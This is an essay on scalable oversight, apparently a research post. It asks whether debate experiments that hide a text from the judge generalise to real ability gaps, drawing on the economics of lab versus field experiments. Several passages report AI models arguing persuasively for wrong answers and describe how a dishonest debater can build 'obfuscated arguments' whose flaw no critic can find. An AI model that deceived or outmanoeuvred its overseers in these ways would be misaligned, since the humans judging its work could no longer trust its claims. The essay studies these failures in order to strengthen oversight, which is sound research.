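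Two other studies come closer because their questions have known answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people were paid for correct quiz answers. They got 70.2% right alone, 62.4% when human persuaders, who were also paid for success, argued for the wrong answer, and 55.1% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Still, people rejected the model's false answer more often than they accepted it, and the model became less persuasive as the quiz went on.

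Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested people on questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, with no text hidden from them. Participants answered first, then discussed some of the questions with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. Without feedback on their final answers, participants were persuaded 48% of the time by an assistant that was always wrong and 38% of the time by one that was always right. With feedback after each conversation, they learned to distrust the assistant that was always wrong, which then persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for the one that was always right. Human overseers of very capable AI would often have to work without such feedback.

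So a dishonest adviser can now exploit non-experts on short reasoning questions, which the NYU pilots failed to achieve. But these questions may be unusually easy to lie about. In a preliminary test, undergraduates answered only 47% of them correctly, and only 19% got one question right, so the false answer must sometimes have been the more intuitive one. Jones and colleagues also found that the AI had trouble defending some wrong positions coherently. A long program or proof would give it more to keep consistent. A more persuasive model can also still refuse to lie, which was one of the two problems with Claude 3 Opus.

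### The defenders' reply

Researchers who hide text can cite the NYU project in support. The project used a real gap in expertise, but its honest debaters made mistakes, its dishonest debaters barely tried, and its judges could partly work out the answers. Any of these problems could have hidden a benefit from debate or made one appear where there was none. After two pilots, the team had learned almost nothing about debate, though it had learned a good deal about the models' limitations.

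Hiding a story from the judge avoids most of this, and even a mediocre liar can mislead a judge who can't check what has been left out. A positive result shows that true information can reach the judge even when an opponent is trying to obscure it. That finding is modest, but a negative result would count heavily against debate, since a protocol that fails when the judge can understand all the evidence is unlikely to succeed when they can't.

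The reply is a better reason to run hidden-text experiments than to generalise from them. They are cleaner partly because they leave out the difficulty the critics care about. All such experiments, with or without a hidden text, also assume that current models can simulate dishonesty reasonably well, as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out. Hiding the text makes weak lies more effective, which helps the experiment run but may make the protocol look better than it would against a capable liar.

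The practical argument has also lost some force since 2024, because a study that hides nothing can now end differently from the NYU project. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports gains on code and logic problems, provided that the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checks the critic's claims.

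## The case that only the direction of a laboratory result carries over

Supporters and critics of hidden text disagree about whether it gives the judge the right weakness. Economists and psychologists have had a similar argument about their own artificial experiments, in which students often play games for small sums of money. One position is that an unrealistic experiment can show the direction of an effect but seldom its size.

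Economists say a result has quantitative external validity if the size of the effect holds for other people, tasks and places, and qualitative external validity if at least its direction does. If a teaching method raised test scores by ten points in a laboratory but by two points in ordinary schools, the laboratory result would have only qualitative external validity.

### Generosity under observation

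In the dictator game, a player receives a sum such as $10 and decides how much of it to give to a stranger, who has no say. More than 60% of players usually give something, and the average gift is about a fifth of the money. Economists have used results from this and similar games to argue that concern for others is important in many real markets. Levitt and List (2007) thought this inference was unsafe in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* They pointed out that a successful trader is very unlikely to find the person who lost on a deal and hand over much of the day's profit, although players in some experiments routinely do something similar.

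They suggested that people weigh money against morality, and wrote a person's utility as

U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

Here a is the action, v the stakes, n the strength of social norms against the action, and s the scrutiny from other people. W is the value the person gets from their wealth, and M is the moral gain or loss from the action. Scrutiny increases the moral loss from a selfish choice, so people should give more when they know an experimenter is recording what they do. Higher stakes usually make money count for more.

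The experiments that Levitt and List review partly support this. In one, the share of players who gave at least $3 out of $10 fell from 46% to 16% when the experimenter could no longer tell who had given what, although other researchers' data cast doubt on that result. In another, raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the median gift from 40% of the money to 20%, but a separate study found no perceptible difference between $10 and $40. Levitt and List also worried that participants bring habits from everyday life that an experimenter can't remove, and that students who volunteer for experiments may be more cooperative than people who choose to work in a competitive market.

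These biases don't all run in the same direction. Parents deciding in front of their children, or contestants on television, may face more scrutiny than they would in a laboratory, so an experiment could understate their generosity. Levitt and List objected to treating the amount of generosity in a game as a measure of generosity elsewhere, but they didn't deny that people care about others. They also accepted that experiments focused on "qualitative insights" could give researchers a first understanding of how something works.

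### Camerer's reply

Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, summarise a long reply to Levitt and List by the experimental economist Colin Camerer. Camerer argued that the features Levitt and List listed make less difference than they suggested, and that researchers can change most of them to resemble a particular setting. The main exception is observation, because the rules that protect participants usually require experimenters to observe them openly. Camerer also compared estimates of how strongly people dislike losses and how much they prefer immediate rewards. Estimates varied about as much among laboratory studies, and among field studies, as they did between the two groups. Some apparent failures of the laboratory may therefore be ordinary variation between studies.

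More controversially, Camerer held that generalisation matters only for some experiments. Forecasting a policy's effects requires results that hold where the policy will apply, but in his view, researchers looking for general principles needn't ask whether a result holds in any particular place. The psychologist Douglas Mook had argued similarly in 1983 that many experiments test a theory's predictions and aren't meant to describe life outside the laboratory. Levitt and List accept a limited version of this, because an artificial environment can provide a clean first test of a theory.

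Kessler and Vesterlund reject Camerer's version, arguing that a principle is general only if it applies in other places with similar characteristics. They add that experimenters who expect the direction of a result to change outside the laboratory shouldn't bother to run the experiment. Mook's defence seems strongest for refutations. If a theory claims to hold everywhere, a failure in the laboratory counts against it, however odd the setting. The defence is less useful to someone who has a positive result and wants to know what to expect elsewhere.

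Al-Ubaydli and List (2013), in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, answered Camerer directly. They argued that making a laboratory more realistic doesn't solve the problem of selection. Let y₁ be a person's outcome with some treatment and y₀ the same person's outcome without it, and let p = 1 for people who agree to take part and p = 0 for those who don't. Even a perfectly randomised laboratory experiment estimates only

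the average of y₁ − y₀ among people with p = 1

To apply the estimate to everyone else, a researcher has to assume that the treatment would affect them as much as it affected the participants. That assumption fails if, for example, people volunteer because they expect to benefit. Al-Ubaydli and List cite a study of 892 economics students, which found that those with less money, more free time and more interest in economics were more likely to come to the laboratory. Under simplifying assumptions, the study estimated that such students would be over-represented by more than two to one. However, Al-Ubaydli and List acknowledge that they hadn't found much evidence that selection made a difference in their own field work.

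Al-Ubaydli and List also disputed Camerer's claim that there was no replicated evidence that laboratory results fail to generalise when researchers deliberately match the laboratory to the field. They replied that several studies show that observation makes people more generous, so the laboratory overstates generosity. Camerer had also reanalysed some of the data from List's experiments with sports-card dealers, using less common statistical tests, and found weaker results. Al-Ubaydli and List objected that he had discarded hundreds of observations. But the two sides agree that dealers supplied better cards for the same price when they knew they were in an experiment. Al-Ubaydli and List also approvingly quote Kessler and Vesterlund's remark that the two sides disagree little, if at all, about whether the direction of laboratory results carries over.

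### Why direction is easier to carry over than size

Kessler and Vesterlund explain the difference with a framework from the economists Armin Falk and James Heckman. Suppose an outcome Y depends on all of its causes:

Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N)

An experimenter changes X₁ and holds the other causes fixed, often at levels that are unusual outside the laboratory. The size of the effect is sure to carry over if the function has the form

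Y = bX₁ + g(X₂, …, X_N)

For the size of an effect to carry over, raising X₁ by one unit must add b to the outcome Y whatever the values of the other causes. This is a strong assumption because it rules out any interaction between X₁ and the people, stakes or surroundings. For the direction to carry over, Y only has to keep moving the same way as X₁ rises, and changes in the other causes must not reverse that relationship.

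Kessler and Vesterlund's main example is the winner's curse. When several companies bid for something of uncertain value, such as an oil field, the winner tends to be whoever overestimated it most, and may pay too much. In experiments with students, adding bidders raised the seller's revenue, while public information about the item's value lowered it. Oil executives might understand the problem better than students do, which would make both effects smaller. But adding bidders should still add people who fall for the curse, and information should still help them. Professionals in a later experiment fell for the curse too. Kessler and Vesterlund also cite a review of 13 studies that compared professionals with students in standard games. Only one of the studies found that professionals acted more as economic theory predicts.

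Whether the direction carries over still depends on how the result is described. List found that sports-card sellers discriminated against women, using a buyer's sex to guess how much the buyer would pay. In taxi negotiations in Lima, similar guesswork led to worse outcomes for men, who were willing to pay more for a ride than women were. The principle that sellers use a buyer's sex to guess willingness to pay held in both places, but a prediction that women would fare worse in Lima would have been wrong.

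Kessler and Vesterlund also treat successes and failures differently. If a cause has no effect in a controlled experiment, they think it's unlikely to have one in a more complicated setting. A success makes an effect elsewhere more likely but calls for further tests. They quote the economist Arthur Schram's comparison with a new aeroplane, which needs more tests after the wind tunnel before it carries passengers. Their view of failures assumes that the cause had a fair chance to work in the experiment, which debate didn't have in the pilot studies with non-programmers.

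Some results have also reversed direction between the laboratory and the field, which is a difficulty for this view. All-pay charity auctions, where everybody pays their bid, raised more money than other formats in theory and in laboratory experiments, but less in the field, because potential donors could stay away. Laboratory and field studies also produced different results on whether sealed-bid auctions earn more than Dutch auctions, where the price falls until somebody accepts it. Researchers found in a later experiment that the difference came from how quickly the price fell. Kessler and Vesterlund attribute such cases to errors in the experimenter's model of the situation. They separate features that come with laboratory methods, such as scrutiny and the use of volunteers, from features of the task that an experimenter could have set differently. They say they know of no evidence that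 the differences debated by Levitt and List on one side and Camerer on the other had ever reversed an effect.

This makes their claim narrower than it first appears. A charity that chose an all-pay auction because of the laboratory results would have lost money, whichever kind of feature was responsible. Both reversals also involved a ranking of two procedures, which seems significant because each procedure has advantages and drawbacks, and a change in conditions can change which one does better. With the winner's curse, there is a specific reason to expect more bidders to move revenue in the same direction almost everywhere.

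### How closely laboratory and field effects agree

Individual examples can support either side of this dispute. Camerer had examined six close comparisons, but judged agreement by different standards, such as effects with the same sign in one case and similar coefficients in another. Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, tried to apply one standard throughout. They collected about 80 papers and kept 12 pairs of studies in which the researchers had set out to compare a laboratory experiment with a field experiment and assigned people to treatments at random or nearly so.

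The paired studies often differed in their details. One pair compared bribery among Canadian students with bribery among temporary workers in Burkina Faso. Another compared competition in computer mazes in the laboratory with competition in footraces in a playground. Because outcomes such as mazes solved and running times have different units, Coppock and Green converted each effect into standard deviations of the control group's results. They calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the laboratory and field effects fall in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Across 21 pairs of effects, it was 0.73.

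That is a strong relationship given how much the studies differed and how small they were, with a median of about 40 people per condition. But it is based on a modest amount of evidence. Coppock and Green included only one of the 17 outcomes from one study so that that study wouldn't dominate the results. With all 17, the correlation fell to 0.56. When they removed as many as ten of the 21 pairs in different combinations, the middle half of the correlations stayed between roughly 0.6 and 0.8, although a few combinations produced a perfect correlation or one below zero.

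Laboratory and field effects can be highly correlated and still differ greatly in size. If every field effect were exactly a tenth of its laboratory counterpart, the correlation would be 1. Even if the average shrinkage were known, predictions of a new field effect's size would be imprecise. Coppock and Green found an ordinary correlation, which uses the sizes of the effects as well as their order, of 0.64. For a correlation r, the typical error in predicting a field effect from a laboratory effect is √(1 − r²) times the error without the laboratory result. With r = 0.64 this is about 0.77, so the laboratory result removes less than a quarter of the error. Coppock and Green estimate that the correlation would be 0.80 without the noise from small samples, in which case the laboratory result would remove 40% of the error.

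The same figure gives a rough idea of how often the direction would agree. Suppose that laboratory and field effects both follow a bell curve centred on zero. The chance that a pair has the same sign is then

½ + arcsin(r)/π

which is about 72% for r = 0.64. It rises to 80% if the laboratory effect is one standard deviation from zero, and 95% if it is two. Real effects needn't be centred on zero, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a large laboratory effect is a much better guide to direction than a small one.

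Selective publication could make even this too optimistic. Coppock and Green illustrate the problem with eight invented pairs of effects:

| Pair | Laboratory effect | Field effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 7 | −2.0 | 1.5 |
| 8 | −2.0 | 2.0 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.14. If the researcher never reports pairs 1 and 5, it rises to 0.76, close to the figure Coppock and Green found in the real literature. Even a high correlation doesn't guarantee agreement about direction, because it only measures whether larger effects in one column go with larger effects in the other. Among the six remaining pairs, the laboratory and field effects have opposite signs in pairs 7 and 8.

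Nobody knows how many disappointing comparisons researchers have left unpublished. But journals may also favour striking disagreements, which would lower the correlation. Coppock and Green say that in most of their pairs, researchers ran the field experiment to confirm or challenge an existing laboratory result. They would like researchers to start from well-studied field effects and look for them in the laboratory, which would better test whether laboratory experiments can replace field experiments.

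The size of a laboratory effect sometimes carries over as well as its direction. *Scientific Inference from Field and Laboratory Economic Experiments* (Tan, Zhao and Zizzo, 2023) cites research by Herbst and Mas (2015) on how much people's output at work depends on the productivity of those around them, in which the laboratory and field estimates were of comparable size. But a researcher who has only the laboratory result can't tell whether its size will carry over.

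### Predicting people and predicting effects

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) found a less encouraging result in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, which tested whether people who are generous in games are also generous outside them. They invited 363 people to a laboratory in London on three days of the same week. On the first day, participants reported how often they had done things such as giving to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second, they played seven games of generosity, trust and cooperation for real money.

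On the third day, participants did an unrelated task and received £30 in notes and coins, so that everyone had change. As each participant left, the researchers staged one of five situations. A man asked for help carrying two large but light boxes, asked to borrow a phone, or collected money for a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's own research. Of those asked, 88% carried the boxes, 70% lent their phones, and between 33% and 58% gave money, depending on the cause.

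Participants' choices in the games barely predicted who would help. Of 48 correlations between decisions in the games and behaviour outside them, only one was statistically significant, when chance alone would produce two or three. The games were slightly better at predicting what people said they had done in the past, but none of those correlations exceeded 0.2. The journal version, *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019), reports the same overall conclusion. Each staged situation involved only 44 to 73 people, so the study could easily have missed a weak link between one game and one situation. But if weak links had been common, more than one of the 48 correlations would probably have been significant.

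This is consistent with Coppock and Green, because the two papers measure different things. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez asked whether a person's behaviour in one setting predicts their behaviour in another. Coppock and Green asked whether a treatment that changes average behaviour in the laboratory also changes it in the field. They excluded studies that only measured a level of behaviour, noting that a matching level wouldn't guarantee a matching response to treatment. A matching response wouldn't guarantee a matching level either. For example, removing anonymity could make people more generous in both a game and a charity collection, even if the most generous players were not the most generous donors.

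Levels can also be badly wrong even when behavior in the two settings is related. Al-Ubaydli and List describe an experiment in which students could give money to two university funds they had previously been able to support. Giving in the laboratory was positively correlated with giving outside it, but students who had never contributed before gave more than half of their laboratory money.

### Field experiments have the same problem

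Levitt and List's criticism led some economists to treat field experiments as the better method. The share of laboratory experiments in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, has more than halved since 2000. In *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, List (2026) considers this trend a mistake. He argues that laboratory and field experiments estimate different quantities. A laboratory can create the exact conditions a theory describes. A natural field experiment, in which people don't know that anyone is studying them, estimates the average effect in a market as it operates. If the field estimate is smaller, the laboratory estimate may still be correct for the people and conditions in the laboratory.

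List also collects evidence that effect sizes are unstable even between similar studies. In a large project to repeat psychology experiments, fewer than 40% produced significant results again, and the effects were roughly half their original size. About two thirds of experiments in economics held up in a similar project, also with smaller effects. This is probably partly because the original studies were small or selectively published, but design details also matter. When researchers randomly assigned thousands of participants to different experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, the results varied between designs by about 1.6 times the average sampling error. Another analysis found that allowing for differences in design and statistical method would roughly double the usual margins of error. An accuracy or effect size from a single experiment is therefore less certain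 than its published margin of error suggests, even as a prediction for another laboratory.

Tan and colleagues question whether economists avoid these difficulties by moving from the laboratory to the field. They reviewed 520 experimental papers published in 21 leading economics journals in 2018 and 2019, and compared the claims in each paper with the people and conditions studied. They checked five points: the country, the participants' profession, age and gender, and what was at stake, such as money, effort or health. A paper matched its claim on country, for example, if the study was of Ugandan schools and the conclusions were only about Uganda.

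Only about one field experiment in five matched its own claims on at least three of the five points. In every type of field experiment, at most 16% matched on country. Many papers lacked the information to assess age or gender, and Tan and colleagues counted missing information as a mismatch, which makes the overall match rate look lower. But when they used only profession, country and what was at stake, one in ten natural field experiments matched on all three, and almost none of the other types did.

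The test is strict, and Tan and colleagues stress that a claim can reasonably go beyond the data. Research on how hunger affects decisions may well apply outside the Shanghai clinic where it took place, because hunger probably works in much the same way elsewhere. They argue that the need for such reasoning depends on what a researcher claims. An experiment with realistic participants can still require a large leap if the conclusion is about different people or a different task. The stakes in natural field experiments matched those in their claims more often, in about 60% of cases, but papers that tested policies accounted for the entire difference.

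### What this means for debate and consultancy

On this view, a researcher should trust the finding that debate beats consultancy more than the accuracy figures behind it. The percentages in Khan and colleagues' experiment depend on the stories, the judges and the software that verified quotations, while the ranking might survive changes in all three. But Kessler and Vesterlund's defence of direction applies better to a change of participants or stakes than to the step from a hidden text to a real ability gap, because a judge who has the text but can't follow the argument faces a different task. That step is more like changing the speed of an auction than replacing students with executives, and the auction studies found that a ranking of two procedures, which is also what debate against consultancy is, can reverse. The ranking isn't entirely stable even with hidden text, since Michael and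 colleagues found no advantage for debate when GPT-4 replaced their human debaters. It is a reasonable first guess about judges who lack ability, but researchers still need to test it on such judges.

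## Whether missing facts and missing ability are the same kind of limit

A judge can miss a mistake in an AI's work because they can't see the relevant fact (a limit on access), because they can see everything but don't find the mistake in the time available (a limit on search), or because they see the mistake but don't realise it is one (a limit on recognition). Hiding a story from the judge restricts access, while a real ability gap can involve search, recognition or both. Help that overcomes one limit may do nothing for another.

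### An argument with one wrong step

Suppose an argument has 50 steps, all of them visible, and one is wrong. A judge has time to check five steps, picks them at random, and recognises a flaw half the time when looking at one. The chance of catching the mistake is

5/50 × 0.5 = 0.05

Now suppose a critic knows where the flaw is and points to it. The judge is certain to look at the right step, so the chance of catching the flaw rises to 0.5. It rises no further because the judge still fails to recognise half of all flaws. Without a critic, training the judge to recognise every flaw would only raise the chance to 0.1. So the critic helps more than the training at first, but once the critic has pointed to the flaw, only better recognition can raise the chance further.

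More evidence can keep bringing a judge who hasn't read a story closer to certainty. Suppose two answers seem equally likely, and a debater produces a verified quote that is nine times as likely to exist if the first answer is correct. The odds move from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 90%. A second, independent quote of the same strength would move them to 81:1, or almost 99%. The judge of the 50-step argument, by contrast, stays at 0.5 however often the critic points to the same step.

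The calculation for the story assumes that the judge can tell how strongly a quote supports an answer. That is usually reasonable for everyday prose. Very few of the judges' errors in Khan and colleagues' experiment involved faulty logic, which suggests that the experiment hardly tested this ability.

A critic can also explain why the step is wrong, but the judge must then recognise whether the critic or the defender is right. Poor recognition can also make judges search less effectively, as when non-programmers in the NYU pilots used a search engine to look up variable names.

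### Rivals who can conceal facts but not invent them

Economists use disclosure games to study limits on access to facts. In these games, an interested party can reveal or conceal facts it knows, but can't lie about what it reveals. Software that verifies quotes imposes roughly the same rule on debaters.

Suppose a seller has a certificate that grades a product from 1 to 10 and can choose whether to show it. A seller with a 10 will show it. A buyer who understands this will assume that a seller who shows nothing has at most a 9, so a seller with a 9 will show the certificate too, and the same reasoning continues down the scale. The buyer learns the grade even if no rival seller exposes it, provided the buyer knows the certificate exists and treats silence as a sign of a low grade.

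*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when a decision maker needs competition between the parties who supply information. A sophisticated decision maker who knows what the parties want and what sort of facts they hold may not need it. A less sophisticated one can be misled by a single party, but competition can protect them if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one party then has a reason to reveal what the other conceals.

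This is close to the reasoning behind debate in which the story is hidden from the judge. A judge who trusts a lone consultant too readily resembles the unsophisticated buyer, and an opposing debater supplies the passage the consultant left out. The reasoning also fits the finding that most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from hearing both sides, and that rebuttal added little. If the main problem is concealment, two opposed parties can solve much of it without replying to each other.

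The facts have to be verifiable, however. Irving and colleagues remark that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin is never revealed. The decision maker in a disclosure game also understands every fact once it is revealed. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect debate to help a judge who hasn't read a story, but no reason to expect it to help a judge who has read a proof and can't follow it.

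### Finding a mistake among a million steps

Most of the theory about debate concerns search. Irving and colleagues compared debate to an interactive proof, in which a verifier with little computing power questions powerful provers it doesn't trust. For example, they consider counting the primes in an enormous range. One debater, Alice, states the total and the number of primes in each half of the range. If her total is wrong and the counts for the two halves add up to it, at least one of those counts must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way. They continue until they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

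With a range of about a billion numbers, this takes 30 rounds. The judge does some addition and checks one number, whereas counting all the primes directly would be far too much work. In complexity theory terms, debate could let a judge limited to polynomial time settle any problem in the class PSPACE. Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, and PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve when its memory is limited in the same way. Without debate, such a judge can only check answers that come with a reasonably short proof. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy because it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

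Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate the judge needs to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, or binary digits, that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict whatever a dishonest debater does. In their main method, Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation, and Bob names a step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads which step Bob named, the result Alice gave for it, and its two inputs. For a computation of s steps this takes at most about

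log₂(s) + 3 bits

That is about 9 bits for 50 steps and 23 bits for a million. Almost all of the judge's reading goes to finding where to look, and the check itself takes three bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. They give a figure of around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. That figure is the minimum for a problem in which every bit matters, and the theorem allows some multiple of it. For example, if verifying the original debate took a trillion steps, the formula above would give 43 bits, which is still very little to read.

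If the critic can find the mistake, the length of the argument hardly matters. This is a strong reason to expect debate to help with at least one part of a real ability gap, and hidden-story experiments don't provide that reason. But the result requires debaters with unlimited computing power and a last step so simple that the judge can't get it wrong.

### When the critic can't find the mistake either

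Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people about physics questions and found a tactic that defeats the critic. *Debate update* (2020) describes how a dishonest debater can often build an "obfuscated argument", a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being the faulty one.

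Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a very large number of the kind used in encryption. The honest debater says that it has prime factors and cites a mathematical test that shows this without finding them. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it, so it has none. At least one of these claims must be false. But the dishonest debater can keep splitting the range, and to know reliably which claim to challenge, the honest debater would have to be able to factor the number, which the encryption relies on being hard. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that some step in the proof that the test works must be wrong, but that it's hard to say which.

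Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking the test, so a failure to find the factors means very little. The physics arguments worried them more because they looked like honest ones. The dishonest debater builds one by adding many plausible supporting claims, each of which is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. A wrong answer will then rest on a number of false claims, and the debater needn't know which.

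Honest arguments were also long and fragile. One already contained around 30 claims with less than half of it laid out. Where the debaters had reached a final disagreement, their probabilities were at most as far apart as about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

In the 50-step example, a critic who knows only that the conclusion is wrong is no better than the judge at choosing which steps to check, so the chance of catching the mistake falls from 0.5 back to 0.05. Hiding a story from the judge seldom creates this search problem for a debater, because a debater with the whole text can usually find the relevant passage.

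These debates were exploratory and not a controlled experiment, so they show that the tactic can work but not how often it would. Barnes has since said that the honest debaters may have used poor tactics and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

### Exchanging recognition for search

When a judge can't recognise flaws in an argument, an obvious remedy is to divide each step into smaller ones until the judge can follow them all. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that making every step simple enough for a person may turn an argument short enough for an AI to check into one too long for the AI even to write out. If each of the 50 steps became 1,000 small ones, the judge might recognise any flaw, but the critic would have to find it among 50,000 steps.

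That is a good exchange if the critic knows where to look, but the critic may not, because experts often reach a conclusion through different reasoning from what they would use to explain it to a lay person. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert can be justifiably 90% confident in far more cases than they could defend in steps a lay person can verify. The expert may trust a concept because it has worked in many past problems, but that experience gives little help in finding an error in a long argument that avoids the concept.

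Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, responded by changing the critic's job. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller claims, but Bob, the estimator, now only estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that smaller claim, and a human judges the last one. Alice's reward is larger the further Bob's estimates are from the truth, but only if she named the direction of the error correctly.

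Suppose Alice presents the 50 steps and neither she nor Bob knows which one is wrong. Bob can say that each has a 98% chance of being right. Alice will therefore almost certainly pick a sound step, where Bob's estimate is off by only two percentage points, so she gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself. Bob does need more computation than Alice, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the amount stays manageable if she divides each claim into a small, fixed number of parts.

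The cost is that some true arguments fail as well. For an honest Alice to win, her argument must be stable. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then the chance that this overturns the conclusion must be at most

ρ × ε

where ρ is a fixed number, ideally a small one. Consider the claim that most studies of a drug show that it works, when two thirds of them do. To reverse the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. Here ρ is 4. In a proof whose 50 steps must all be right, an error chance of only 1/50 at each step can be enough to guarantee that the conclusion fails, provided exactly one error always occurs. Here ρ is 50. The method leans towards rejecting such arguments, whether or not they are sound.

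In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes admired the technical work but said the method didn't solve the examples in her original post. She thought the difficulty had always been telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting both. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. The paper's first version also defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the error. UK AISI's agenda lists an experiment with human participants as work still to be done.

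*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method for the same class of problems and shows how much of the restriction is unavoidable. In this method, Alice loses if Bob objects that her conclusion depends too heavily on individual claims. Otherwise he picks one of her claims at random, with better odds for those that matter most, and they examine it further. If Alice says that two thirds of papers support her and she is wrong that a majority do, at least a quarter of the papers she counted must fail to support her, and Bob has at least that chance of picking one. If she cites 50 papers out of 99, one bad paper could reverse the result, and Bob may have to check all 50.

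When Alice divides her claims repeatedly, the guaranteed chance of catching a lie shrinks to 1/ρᵈ after d rounds. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, it is 1 in 64, so Bob needs many repetitions. Li and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better on such an argument if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and getting answers. They say all earlier theory of debate uses human judgement this way.

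A mathematical proof is about the hardest kind of argument to oversee, because one wrong sign can ruin it, as happened with OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts. A conclusion supported by many independent studies is much easier to oversee. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future methods might require computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use debate only for other claims.

### What happens if the judge gets the last step wrong

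All of these methods end with the judge answering a small question, and the theorems assume the answer is correct. In the prime-counting debate, the question is whether one number is prime. In the later work, it can be any question that people can answer, and the human is modelled as an oracle, a device that returns the answer on request. If the judge recognises only half of all flaws, the judge will miss the other half even when the debate always leads to the step that contains the flaw.

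Using several judges makes random mistakes manageable. If five judges independently check a flawed step and each has an even chance of recognising the flaw, at least one will recognise it 97% of the time, although acting on a single objection also means rejecting more sound steps. But if all five lack the same training, they may all miss the flaw for the same reason, and adding judges would then not help. When people judge work beyond their ability, shared gaps like this are probably more common than random mistakes.

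Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a partial remedy. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice's opponent, Bob, may then overwrite the human's answers on up to that share of questions, so Alice can win only with an argument that would hold even if the human were wrong on them.

It is hard to say which questions the share refers to. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, while debaters trained to win learn to end every debate on a question from that 1%. A low error rate on ordinary questions would then not guarantee that people judge debates correctly. A reader also asked how anyone could measure the error rate on questions without known answers. One reply suggested paying larger teams of experts to produce better answers, but the scoring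 problem returns when the questions are too hard for the experts.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that we should expect this kind of error if AI agents take over much of alignment research. Many of the tasks have no clear criteria, and humans make systematic errors in judging them, so mistakes could go undetected even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone.

### Treating limited thinking as limited information

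The best case for treating all these limits as one kind comes from the economist Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention. In this theory, people have far more information in front of them than they can process, so they choose what to attend to, and taking in more information requires more effort. Someone looking at a full page of prices may therefore act as if they had received a blurred copy. In these terms, a judge who sees all 50 steps and a judge who can't see the story are both acting on an incomplete signal.

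Suppose an unskilled judge objects to 50% of flawed steps and 20% of sound ones. An objection is 2.5 times as likely if the step is flawed, so it raises the probability of a flaw from 50% to about 71%. A researcher could hide the step from a skilled judge and provide a report with the same error rates. If the unskilled judge simply went by their own judgment of the step and the skilled judge by the report, they would be equally accurate. In the earlier notation, A(D) would equal R(D), so the stand-in would reproduce the accuracy of direct answering.

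But a protocol changes what the judge has to work with, and the two judges would respond differently. If a debater shows them the step itself, most of the skilled judge's errors disappear, but the unskilled judge gets no new information because they have already seen it. A researcher who wants to know whether debate will help two judges equally therefore can't find out by matching them on their accuracy without help.

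The usual measure of information also doesn't capture what makes a question hard. Whether a sign should be plus or minus is at most one bit of information for anybody, but a mathematician may settle it in seconds and a lay person may not be able to settle it at all. Hiding a text does not measure this gap in ability. A defender of the theory could describe the gap as the extra effort a lay person needs per bit, which may be useful, but hiding a text does not measure that effort either.

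People can learn from a valid proof even when they already know its premises. Standard models of information rule this out, because they assume that a person who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. *Fact-Free Learning* (Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) studies a related case, in which people are surprised by a pattern in what they already knew. It argues that this happens partly because such patterns are computationally hard to find.

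Their example is a search for a few variables that predict an outcome well, as measured by R², the share of the outcome's variation that they account for. Suppose someone has data on 100 characteristics of many countries and wants five that together predict economic growth. There are about 75 million possible sets of five. A person told which five to use could learn a great deal, even though every number was already in their table.

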